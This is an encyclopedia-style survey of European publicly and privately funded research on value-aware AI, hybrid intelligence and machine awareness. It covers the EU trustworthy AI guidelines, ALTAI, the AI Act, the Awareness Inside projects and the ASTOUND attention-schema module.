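# European research programmes on value-aware and hybrid-intelligence AI

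## Values, norms and alignment in publicly funded AI research

Value-aware AI explicitly represents human values and norms and uses them to make and justify decisions and recommendations. Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence to augment people rather than replace them. Since about 2018, the European Union, several national governments and a group of Swedish charitable foundations have funded research on both, and related work on how to check autonomous machines against legal and ethical requirements. The main examples are the EU's Awareness Inside call and its VALAWAI project, the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre, the Swedish programme WASP-HS and the British Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Much of this work draws on the idea of "trustworthy AI", which an EU expert group defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out in seven requirements.

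### A hospital protocol as an example

Suppose a hospital's intensive care protocol requires doctors to get consent from conscious, competent patients before putting them on a ventilator. The protocol is a norm, a rule of behaviour that obliges, permits or prohibits something. It serves patient autonomy, which is a value, something that a person or group considers important and uses to judge actions and outcomes. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) bases work with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on four basic values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice.

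These values can conflict, as autonomy and beneficence do when a patient refuses a ventilator that would probably save her life. A value system is a set of values together with the priorities that a person or group gives them. A doctor who respects the refusal and a relative who wants to override it may therefore hold exactly the same values but prioritise them differently. The hospital ward is a multiagent system, a system of interacting decision-makers that may be people, robots or software.

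Real protocols rarely serve only one value. Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, points out that medical protocols come out of social consensus and top-down enforcement, and reflect economic considerations and religious beliefs as well as patients' rights. Researchers also use the words "value" and "norm" differently. The VALAWAI entry in *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from the Awareness Inside projects, defines values as principles of behaviour, such as not harming others or speaking the truth. These look more like norms, since a person can break them; the values behind them would be safety and honesty.

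### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose a general scheme that models norms as constraints that conduct either meets or breaks, and values as objectives that conduct promotes to varying degrees. For example, a hospital may satisfy a protocol with either a hurried signature at three in the morning or a long talk with a specialist, but the two do not respect the patient's autonomy equally well.

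In their notation, a norm labels some pairs of a state *s* and an action *a* as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Together the norms mark out an acceptable region, *AR*. A value is a function *v*(*s*, *a*) that scores each action in each state. The agent then chooses

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

which is the highest-scoring action among those that the norms leave open. For the patient who refuses the ventilator, the consent rule takes ventilation out of the acceptable region. If *v* measures beneficence, the choice falls on the next best treatment, perhaps oxygen through a mask. Now add a rule that obliges staff to use every available means of preserving life. No action satisfies both rules, the acceptable region is empty, and Sileno and Zurek count this as an unresolved conflict between norms. A ranking of the norms can settle it; failing that,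 a human usually has to.

A designer also has to decide how the system should treat acts that no norm covers. A permissive default accepts anything the norms do not forbid, while a restrictive default accepts only what they expressly permit or require. No hospital writes a rule for every act, so for software on a ward this choice could easily matter more than most individual rules.

Sileno and Zurek offer this as a sketch, and the single score *v* is probably its most fragile part. They accept that values may only partially order the options, in which case there may be no single best action to compute. Hard constraints can also rule out the action that would have done the most good, so someone has to ask whether the norms serve the values that justified them.

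### What "value alignment" is a property of

Value alignment is agreement between stated human values and either the behaviour of an AI system or the effects of a norm. Researchers use the term in both senses, and the European programmes make little sense to a reader who has only one in mind.

Sileno and Zurek describe current alignment research as largely an effort to find and change values inside trained large language models, or to regulate their inputs and outputs. They complain that this work uses very little of the older research on formal norms. On a hospital ward, researchers taking this approach would ask whether a program that recommends treatments gives advice that fits the patient's values.

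A rule can be aligned or misaligned with a value even when no AI is involved. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) formalises this idea by modelling the world as a set of states, a set of actions and the transitions between states that the actions cause. Applying a norm changes the transitions and may create new states. The norm is aligned with a value to the extent that the changed transitions lead to states that are preferable in light of that value. The same method gives a relative score for two norms, so a hospital could use it to compare how well written consent and a recorded conversation support autonomy.

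Osman describes a similar approach with gender equality as the value. An equation, such as one for the gender pay gap, scores each state of the world, and a norm is aligned with equality if the states that follow from it score better. Whether a norm counts as aligned therefore depends on the equation. Osman notes that income inequality alone has many competing formulas, among them the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and a tax rule that looks good under one can look worse under another.

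Scoring a rule by its effects also assumes that people and machines obey it. Steels gives the counterexample of YouTube, which despite significant effort could not enforce its policies against recommending pornography to children. Steels therefore distinguishes norms that reflect values from outcomes that reflect values, and uses a separate term for outcomes that only follow the norms. When a patient signs a consent form without understanding it, for example, the outcome follows the norm but does not reflect the value.

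The broadest use of "alignment" covers a whole institution and the people in it, where the difficulty is deciding whose values count. Osman proposes either aggregating individual value systems into a collective one or helping the group reach agreement through argumentation and negotiation, but concedes that research on aggregation is still at an early stage. Sileno and Zurek distinguish adapting to a collective norm from endorsing it. For example, a nurse may work around a protocol, comply with it while thinking it wrong, or campaign to change it. A recommendation program that conformed perfectly to the protocol would not resolve such disagreements.

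The VALAWAI project has produced more than one account of value awareness. Steels, a partner in the project, counts a system as value-aware if it has a formal representation of the values that determine its behaviour. To distinguish this from alignment, Steels gives the example of a person who knows the rule about red lights but goes through one because no cars are coming. Osman includes alignment in value awareness, requiring a system to identify and understand a human's value system, abide by it, and explain behaviour in terms of it. *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the grant summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, set a still more demanding goal, a component that performs the same function as human moral consciousness. Steels's narrower sense is the most useful for judging results, because a system can represent a patient's values carefully and still recommend the wrong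 thing.

Steels also worries about making norms explicit at all. Parliaments deliberately leave laws partly ambiguous so that courts can apply them flexibly and adapt them as conditions change. A norm written in code loses some of that flexibility, and Steels names technocratic control as perhaps the biggest danger of the approach. Steels, whose own project funded the work, would avoid deploying value-aware AI too hastily in real-world settings until researchers know how to preserve flexibility, privacy and self-determination.

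### How the funders work

The European Innovation Council (EIC) funds risky new technology under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, and its Pathfinder scheme covers the earliest stage. According to the EIC's *What is the EIC Pathfinder?*, grants normally go up to €4 million. Researchers can propose any subject under Pathfinder Open (€166 million in 2026) or apply to Pathfinder Challenges (€96 million), for which the EIC sets the subjects. The EIC opened one such Challenge, Awareness Inside, in June 2021.

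Unlike in an ordinary grant competition, evaluators in a Challenge first assess each proposal separately and then pick a set that combines diversity with synergies, according to the European Innovation Council's *FAQs*. Applicants should set aside at least ten person-months for joint work with the other winners. The EIC also expects immature technology. On the nine-point technology readiness scale, Challenge projects generally start around level 2 and aim for proof of concept or laboratory validation at level 3 or 4, according to *EIC Pathfinder*, a guide from the Swedish technical university KTH. A project like VALAWAI could therefore meet its funder's terms without putting a product into hospitals.

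Dutch Gravitation grants support consortia of scientists doing long-term fundamental research. According to Dialogic's *Evaluation of the gravity programme* (2023), the research council NWO runs the selection and advises the education ministry, and the money comes from the government's direct funding of knowledge institutions. Between 2012 and 2023 the scheme gave 38 consortia €850 million, or about €22 million each, so the Hybrid Intelligence Centre's grant is slightly below average. The consultancy's finished assessment, *Evaluation of the Gravity Programme* (2024), rates the consortia's scientific quality as good but finds that expectations of them could be clearer, possibly with target values. Without such targets, it is harder to judge whether a ten-year programme has succeeded.

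Britain's Strategic Priorities Fund was more closely tied to government. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, manages the fund, which UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* describes as an £830 million investment in 34 programmes. The fund aimed to increase research across disciplines, link research spending more closely to the priorities of government departments, and respond quickly to new opportunities. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) lists the Ministry of Defence, the transport and culture departments and the national security side of the Cabinet Office as partners in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. Responsible AI UK, a later programme with the same lead university, also received UKRI money but is not among the fund's 34 programmes.

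Sweden is the exception to public funding because private charitable foundations fund its programme on how technology affects people, WASP-HS (HS stands for humanities and society). Members of the Wallenberg family set up these foundations, which had awarded about SEK 33 billion since 1917 when they launched the programme (Wallenberg Foundations, 2019). WASP-HS pays for a graduate school with up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research groups and twelve visiting professors. It runs parallel to WASP, a much larger technical programme on AI, autonomous systems and software. According to Stockholm University, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation has committed SEK 4.2 billion to WASP for 2015–2029. This is more than six times the foundations' funding for WASP-HS.

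### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Dates | Money | Lead institution | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness Inside (EU) | From October 2022, up to 60 months | €27 million for 8 projects | EIC as funder; each project has its own coordinator | Explore AI with some or all of the functions of consciousness or awareness, in line with European values |
| VALAWAI (one of the 8) | October 2022 to about September 2026 | €3,926,432 | Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) | Develop AI that understands and follows value systems and explains behaviour in terms of them |
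| Hybrid Intelligence Centre (Netherlands) | 2019–2029 | €19 million or €20 million | VU Amsterdam | Build systems that augment human intelligence instead of replacing it |
| WASP-HS (Sweden) | 2019–2028 | Up to SEK 660 million | Umeå University | Analyse the ethical, economic, labour-market, social and legal sides of AI and autonomous systems |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UK) | From 2020 | £33.9 million | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as funder; hub at the University of Southampton | Make autonomous systems safe, reliable, resilient and ethical, and enable trust in them |
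| Responsible AI UK | From June 2023 | £31 million | University of Southampton | Create trustworthy and secure AI that responds to the needs of society |

The University of Groningen puts the Dutch centre's award at €19.0 million, while Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives €20 million over ten years, most likely the same grant rounded up. UKRI's launch announcement gives £33 million for the British programme, and its page about the fund gives £34 million. The Technopolis evaluation gives £33.9 million, which explains both figures.

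VALAWAI's inferred end date is the end of September 2026. The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022) announced a four-year plan in April 2022, and the European Innovation Council (EIC) gives October 2022 as the start of the Awareness Inside projects. CAVAA, a sister project from the same call, runs from October 2022 to October 2026, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture (CAVAA)*. An extension is possible because the EIC allows the portfolio 60 months, until the end of September 2027.

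The funding is modest once divided across years and partners. VALAWAI's partners share just under €1 million a year, and nearly a quarter of the grant goes to Hospital del Mar and its research institute. Six universities share the Hybrid Intelligence Centre's funding of about €1.9 million a year.

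## The EU's trustworthy AI guidelines and the research calls that followed

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 as part of its strategy for AI. As Smuha explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission wanted the group to produce ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The group's 52 members, who came from companies, universities and civil society, wrote the guidelines in nine months. They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

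### Components, principles and requirements

The group concentrated on two of the three components of trustworthy AI, ethics and robustness, and left the third, lawfulness, mostly to existing law. Robustness has both a technical and a social side.

In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI listed five ethical principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the values of medical ethics that Osman also uses. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and hold someone to account for it. The group took this set of five from AI4People, an earlier project whose authors included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, both members of the group. The final version has only four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence lost its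 separate place, although part of it survives in the sixth of the seven requirements that the group derived from the principles:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: organisations protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it.
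4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and is sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can get redress.

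The four principles are values in the sense used so far. The requirements mix values, such as privacy, with norms, such as the duty to have a fallback plan. The group did not rank the principles or the requirements. In the draft, it accepted that principles can conflict, wrote that "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and advised developers to involve an ethics expert. The guidelines therefore list values without the priorities that would make them a value system, and each developer has to set those priorities.

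### From autonomy to a stop button

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that recommends when to put patients on a ventilator. The relevant principle is respect for human autonomy. The corresponding requirement, human agency and oversight, is that the software should support people's own decisions and that people should supervise it. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turns this requirement into 19 questions, 14 about the software's effect on people and five about oversight.

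Some of the 14 are easy to apply to the ward, such as whether doctors could rely too heavily on the recommendations, whether the hospital has procedures to prevent this, and whether patients could be confused about whether a decision came from an algorithm. For oversight, the hospital first has to say which kind it has. With a human in the loop, a doctor can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it is running. With a human in command, the hospital watches the system's wider effects and decides when to use it at all, and might rule it out for patients who have already refused ventilation. The group then asks whether the supervisors have had specific training and whether there is a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely.

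An earlier version of the list, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019, included a follow-up question about whether the stop procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it, or hand control to a human. The group dropped this question from the final list of July 2020. That seems a loss, since stopping the software in the middle of a treatment is only safe if a doctor is ready to take over.

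ALTAI is a self-assessment. The group set no pass mark, allowed organisations to pick the elements relevant to their system, and declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. A hospital can truthfully answer that it has a stop button without having tested it. Verification means showing by proof, model checking or testing that a system meets a stated requirement. It would need a much more precise question, such as how many seconds may pass between pressing the button and a doctor taking control.

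### How the guidelines reached research money

The guidelines were voluntary, but a funder can make compliance a condition of a grant. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder challenge* (2021), the call text for Awareness Inside, required proposals to comply with "the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence principles". This shows a documented but limited influence. The call text described the desired scientific outcomes in three long paragraphs but gave the principles one sentence, and it did not indicate what evidence would show compliance. The EIC scored proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of implementation, and none of these criteria mentions ethics by name.

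For ethics review, applicants to Horizon Europe complete a self-assessment explaining whether their use of AI could raise concerns about human rights and values. In instructions from before the EU's AI Act became law, which the European Society of Endocrinology reproduces, the Commission "strongly encourages" grant holders to use ALTAI to find and deal with ethical risks.

SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, recommended in *Ethics by Design* that the Commission train Horizon Europe researchers and require applicants to give evidence of ethical AI use. The Commission's research department then asked a panel of experts for guidance. Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, state that they built on the EU expert group's trustworthy AI guidelines and on the results of SHERPA and another EU project, SIENNA. They argue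 that developers should deal with ethical problems while designing a system, when changes are still easy to make, instead of checking the finished product. They assign tasks to each stage of development, and these fit into whatever development method a team already uses.

The guidance is much more specific than the sentence in the call. An AI application must not make decisions about matters such as a person's health without human oversight and a route to redress, a requirement that would apply directly to the ventilator software. Proposals must specify how the researchers will make sure that data about people represents the target population. Dainow and Brey put "MUST" in capitals throughout, even though the document is not mandatory for applicants and is not official EU guidance. The privacy section of the published text still contains what looks like a reviewer's comment asking whether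 to add requirements on data trusts.

The six principles in the ethics guidance largely follow the seven requirements but omit technical robustness, probably because the standard Horizon Europe application form treats robustness as a question of scientific method. As a result, safety in the engineering sense gets little attention in the guidance.

Brey and Dainow (2023) report in *Ethics by design for artificial intelligence* that the Commission has adopted the approach as part of its ethics review of AI projects. If reviewers use it, applicants have a good reason to follow it, although it is optional. Awareness Inside applicants did not have this guidance, because their deadline was 27 October 2021 and it is dated 25 November.

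### TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net

The Commission also funded research on trustworthy AI directly. In a 2020 call known as ICT-48, it chose four European networks of AI research centres (FBK, *TAILOR is one of the four H2020 ICT-48 European networks of AI*). Two of them, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, address concerns close to those in the guidelines.

Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden led TAILOR, which ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *TAILOR*. CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable* describes the project's purpose as providing the scientific basis for trustworthy AI by combining machine learning, optimisation and automated reasoning. CORDIS reports that the network had 54 partners in 20 countries, and that around 100 further laboratories chose to join. The pandemic prevented physical project meetings in the first 18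 months, a serious handicap for a project meant mainly to bring separate research groups together.

Besides joint research, TAILOR ran a doctoral programme and a fund to bring in outside groups. It also produced a research roadmap for 2022–2030. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* introduces the roadmap with the expert group's three terms, "ethical, lawful and robust". The guidelines' influence is clearest in the network's handbook. One entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, presents them as an influential document that "set the stage for Trustworthy AI". Another, *Human Agency and Oversight*, uses ALTAI's 19 questions as a standard for assessing systems.

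CLAIRE, a European association of AI laboratories, lists the dimensions of trustworthiness that TAILOR set out to study. They match the requirements well, as do the principles that Dainow and Brey use:

| Expert group's requirement | Ethics by design principle | TAILOR research dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human agency (oversight sits with accountability) | None |
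| Technical robustness and safety | None | Safety; reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data governance | Data protection and privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency | Explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Individual, social and environmental well-being | Sustainability |
| Accountability | Accountability and oversight | Liability and responsibility |

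TAILOR's dimensions cover six of the seven requirements. The exception is human agency and oversight, which appears in the project's general aims and in the handbook but not as a research dimension of its own.

The match is weaker at the level of work packages, where only one of TAILOR's five research programmes, Trustworthy AI, follows the requirements. The other four dealt with integrating different AI methods, learning how to act, learning and reasoning in social settings, and automating the construction of AI systems. These are established topics in AI research, and the groups involved would probably have worked on them without any guidelines. The project's objective also includes the claim that integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning is the only way to achieve trustworthiness. The seven requirements do not imply this, since a hospital could meet most of them with a simple statistical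 model and good procedures.

HumanE-AI-Net, coordinated by the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, had about 50 partners and focused on AI that works with people. Its research areas were learning and planning with a human in the loop, perception, interaction between people and AI, the effects of AI on society, and the legal and ethical basis of responsible AI. Much of the work was done in "microprojects", short collaborations between researchers at different institutions that had to produce a concrete result such as a paper, dataset or piece of software. The research areas do not follow the seven requirements, but their main focus is human agency and oversight, the requirement that TAILOR's dimensions leave out. Only the legal and ethical strand looks like a direct counterpart to the guidelines. Human-in-the-loop learning was a research topic before the guidelines, and the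 expert group borrowed the term "human-in-the-loop" from it.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (van den Bosch, van Dijck et al., 2019) resembles the EU guidelines, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the guidelines shaped it. The agenda was published seven months after them and says it ensures "close alignment with the European vision of human-centred AI". Its cross-cutting questions include accountability and transparency, but also data efficiency and the ability to generalise, which are goals of computer science. Its central idea, collaboration between humans and AI, comes from the Dutch government's own strategy. The agenda and the guidelines look like products of the same European debate, in which many of the same people took part. That link is much weaker than the one between the guidelines and the Awareness Inside call, where the funder made compliance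 a condition.

### Metzinger's criticism and the replies

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, criticised the guidelines as soon as they came out. In the op-ed extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

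Part of the complaint is about who wrote the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counts 23 company employees among the group's 52 members, or 26 including industry associations, against four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also found the group too dominated by industry. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then successfully pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document.

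The December draft supports part of this account. It includes all four subjects, but only as "critical concerns", and notes that the members could not agree on how serious they were. The softening had therefore begun before the public consultation. It is harder to establish who was responsible. Industry had a great deal of influence, with exactly half the seats, but the main evidence about the meetings comes from two members who lost the argument. Pachl said the term was removed by the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

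The group also disagreed about long-term risk. Its draft listed artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving artificial general intelligence as potential concerns, unlikely but possibly very harmful. In a footnote, the group warned that a system that keeps redesigning itself "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. The draft placed all three concerns in the "very distant future", an estimate that now looks wrong for general AI. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Both were academics, so industry pressure does not explain why the group removed them, although Floridi had recently been willing to join an ethics board at Google.

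The final guidelines keep a short passage on longer-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta go too far when they write that the section disappeared completely. The passage recommends assessing these concerns regularly, but the warning about alignment is gone, and the examples are now in a footnote that adds that many members considered them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final version, shares Metzinger's disappointment. The draft called artificial consciousness "highly problematic" because it could create large amounts of suffering, while the final version mentions it only in part of the footnote. This is awkward for Awareness Inside, because the EIC later funded research on machine awareness and required it to comply with the trustworthy AI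 principles.

Metzinger also objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI", calling it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The group can answer that ALTAI uses an engineering notion, dependability, which it defines as the ability to deliver services that people can justifiably trust, and that this standard can apply to machines. But Metzinger is still right that an unethical government with dependable AI will do its harm more effectively. The requirements on fairness and well-being are supposed to prevent this, but they bind only organisations that choose to apply them.

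A charge of "ethics washing" underlies this debate. Times Higher Education reported in April 2019 that Metzinger told university leaders that companies were organising ethical debates to delay regulation, and urged universities to take over the discussion. The European Commission reported in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines. This reception answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of delay, since companies that wanted to avoid regulation would also welcome practical voluntary guidance.

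In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) describes a more general reply from scholars who warn against turning criticism of ethics washing into a rejection of ethics. Van Maanen partly blames conventional ethics, with its focus on principles, dilemmas and theory, and wants a more political approach. Metzinger never rejected ethics either. In 2020 he and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote its White Paper on AI. A year later he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe an advantage where it had fallen behind the United States and China.

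### What passed into the AI Act and into later calls

The EU did legislate, which is the best evidence against the charge of delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and stated in its explanatory memorandum that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines. The recitals of the final 2024 law also cite the guidelines and their seven requirements. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the Act as a case of "fuzzy ethics" spreading into law.

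The Act kept the stop button. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It also partly restores the question that ALTAI dropped, by requiring the system to halt "in a safe state". Providers do not yet have to comply, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

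Of the guidelines' other requirements, the AI Act turned robustness, data governance and transparency into duties for providers of high-risk systems. It addresses fairness partly through rules on biased data and leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a code of practice spells out those rules.

The Act brought back three of the red lines in some form. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, restricts live face recognition by police in public places, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It excludes military systems, so it does not address autonomous weapons. Metzinger could fairly object that this took five years and that the exceptions for the police are the kind of compromise he wanted to rule out.

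Under the Horizon Europe regulation of 2021, projects funded through the 2025 and 2026 calls must still comply with ethical principles and relevant EU law, which now includes the AI Act. But the Act exempts AI that researchers develop and use solely for science, and most work on a system before it reaches the market. A Pathfinder project that ends with a laboratory prototype can therefore stay almost entirely outside the Act, and the ethics review is still its main check. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a team that moved its ventilator software from the laboratory to a working ward would have to check again whether the Act applies.

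## The Awareness Inside call: eight projects on machine awareness

In its 2021 call, the European Innovation Council (EIC) wrote that research on machine awareness had progressed slowly for decades because it was hard to agree on what it means to be aware. Most theories start from an individual human being, so they are difficult to apply to a robot, a swarm or another species. The EIC therefore asked every applicant for a new concept of awareness that covers systems other than humans, and a way to recognise or measure it. Applicants also had to show, through a proof of principle or a laboratory prototype, that awareness makes a real difference to a technology. They had to set out an approach to engineering awareness, including its limits and its ethical and regulatory requirements. The EIC's suggested applications ranged from self-driving cars to decision support in surgery.

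The EIC wanted aware machines for two reasons, resilience and trust. It reasoned that a system with a real understanding of its situation can adapt its actions to the circumstances, which should make it more resilient. On trust, it cited an argument that people will not accept robots, chatbots or decision support systems as partners unless they can ascribe awareness and "true understanding" to them.

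Winning people's trust is a weak reason to build awareness, since it only concerns what they believe about a machine. A ventilator program that convincingly imitated understanding would win a doctor's trust just as easily as one that understood the patient. The trustworthy AI principles, which the EIC imposed on the same projects, base trust on dependability instead.

### Seven definitions of awareness

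Of the eight funded projects, VALAWAI deals with awareness of values. The other seven each defined awareness differently. In the projects' joint paper, Della Santina and colleagues start with a dictionary definition of awareness, which is roughly knowing that something exists or understanding a situation. They point out that a drone that maps its surroundings is already aware by this standard.

SymAware's definition is the closest to ordinary robotics. The project works on situational awareness for drones and self-driving vehicles that share space with people. Its premise is that existing models describe human operators and cannot cover all the information a machine must act on, so machines need their own formal model. SymAware's architecture gives each vehicle components for knowledge, perception, communication, planning and control, plus a situational awareness block made up of state, intent,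 uncertainty and risk.

Suppose a delivery drone approaches a hospital roof just as a helicopter is taking off. The state covers the drone's position and any nearby obstacles. The intent is where the helicopter is heading, which the drone can learn from a message or infer from the helicopter's movements. The uncertainty is how wrong these estimates could be, and the risk is the danger of a collision, which the drone must account for when planning its route.

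SymAware planned to test this approach in two simulations. One covers drone traffic over a city, with disturbances and hazards, and the other covers highly automated road vehicles, including accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Della Santina and colleagues describe the architecture but report no test results, so SymAware was still a design in early 2024.

METATOOL is about robots that invent tools, as human ancestors did around three million years ago. It defines awareness as an agent's real-time understanding of its own sensory flows, and focuses on how the robot monitors its uncertainty. A robot reaching for an object with a stick would estimate how well the stick is working and how confident it is in that estimate, and might then look for a better tool. The researchers use active inference, a Bayesian model from neuroscience in which an agent acts partly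 to reduce its uncertainty.

EMERGE studies awareness as a property of groups of very simple agents that share no language. Each agent has only local awareness, and through their interaction the group is supposed to develop a representation of its members, its environment and their joint task. The planned applications are modular soft robots, robot swarms, and robots that work beside people.

CAVAA starts from the hypothesis that awareness helps animals survive in a world where much of what matters to them is hidden, such as unexplored places, the future and the intentions of others. It treats consciousness as the coherent experience that results from integrating perception, emotion, memory, cognition and action on a large scale, with a temporary memory that also extracts norms and assigns value. It treats awareness as the "acuity" of that experience. The project planned to implement this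 account in a single architecture and test it in foraging robots, social robots, computer games and a health coach.

The last two definitions before ASTOUND's are harder for the EIC to measure. SUST(AI)N aims to give a smart building "C2 consciousness", a neuroscience term for self-monitoring, through sensors that share their processing. By 2024 it had built a processor for the sensor nodes and tested solar cells to power them. SYMBIOTIK, which designs data displays that adapt to the user's emotions and situation, calls awareness "a latent property of a properly organized system", a definition too vague to test.

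Della Santina and colleagues report that the projects' positions on consciousness range from "direct opposition (EMERGE)" to that of ASTOUND, which uses "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" mostly as synonyms. They present their paper as a step towards a common framework.

The admission is a problem for the EIC's first expected outcome. It is hard to imagine a scale that could compare a swarm's shared representation with a drone's estimate of collision risk. A more useful test for each project is probably whether researchers can remove the awareness component and measure how much worse the system gets, which is close to how ASTOUND stated its hypothesis.

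### ASTOUND: a model of attention for a chatbot

ASTOUND was a three-year project with a recommended EU grant of €3.33 million, coordinated by the Spanish company Indeep AI, according to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*. It built on Attention Schema Theory, proposed by the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who was on the project's team.

The brain uses a simplified model of the body to control movement. Graziano's theory is that the brain also keeps a simplified model, or schema, of its own attention. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that this model leaves out the neural machinery and depicts attention as a kind of non-physical fluid that beams out and lights up objects. On this theory, people who say they are aware of an apple are reporting what the model contains.

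According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ASTOUND's hypothesis is that a chatbot with such a schema would "unambiguously improve" at choosing a register, adapting to the person it is talking to and staying coherent over long conversations. In the first year, Indeep AI and Graziano worked on a version of the schema for transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models.

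Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, describe what is probably this mechanism or a later version of it. At least two of them, Krati Saxena and Guido Manzi, also worked on an ASTOUND study of chatbots. A transformer splits its input into elements, such as words or patches of an image, and computes scores for how strongly each element should draw on every other. The new module sits between these scores and the rest of the network:

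$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \hat{Z} = D\big(c(E(Z))\big), \qquad Z' = Z + \hat{Z}$$

The network computes the matrix of scores *Z* from queries *Q* (the information each element needs) and keys *K* (the information each element provides), and scales it by the size *d<sub>k</sub>* of the keys. An encoder *E* compresses the scores. The step *c* replaces the result with the closest entry in a codebook, a limited list of patterns that the network learns during training, and a decoder *D* expands this entry back into a full set of scores. The network then uses the sum of the reconstructed and original scores. The codebook entries serve as the schema, because each is a crude summary of one way of distributing attention.

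The network learns all of this together by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{VQ}})$$

where *L*<sub>task</sub> penalises wrong answers, *L*<sub>recon</sub> penalises differences between the original and reconstructed scores, *L*<sub>VQ</sub> keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook entries, and λ sets the balance.

The module does less than ASTOUND's own definition requires. In the portfolio paper, the project relates artificial consciousness to an agent's ability to predict where its own attention and that of others will go next. The module only reconstructs the current scores and has no model of anyone else's attention.

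Saxena and colleagues compared networks with and without the module on image and language tasks. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Task | Without module | With module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two questions about images of triangles | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| Questions about simple shapes and their relations | 63.2 | 73.2 |
| Recognising eye diseases | 83.44 | 83.46 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 62.4 |
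| Judging whether a film review is positive | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 90.28 | 90.33 |

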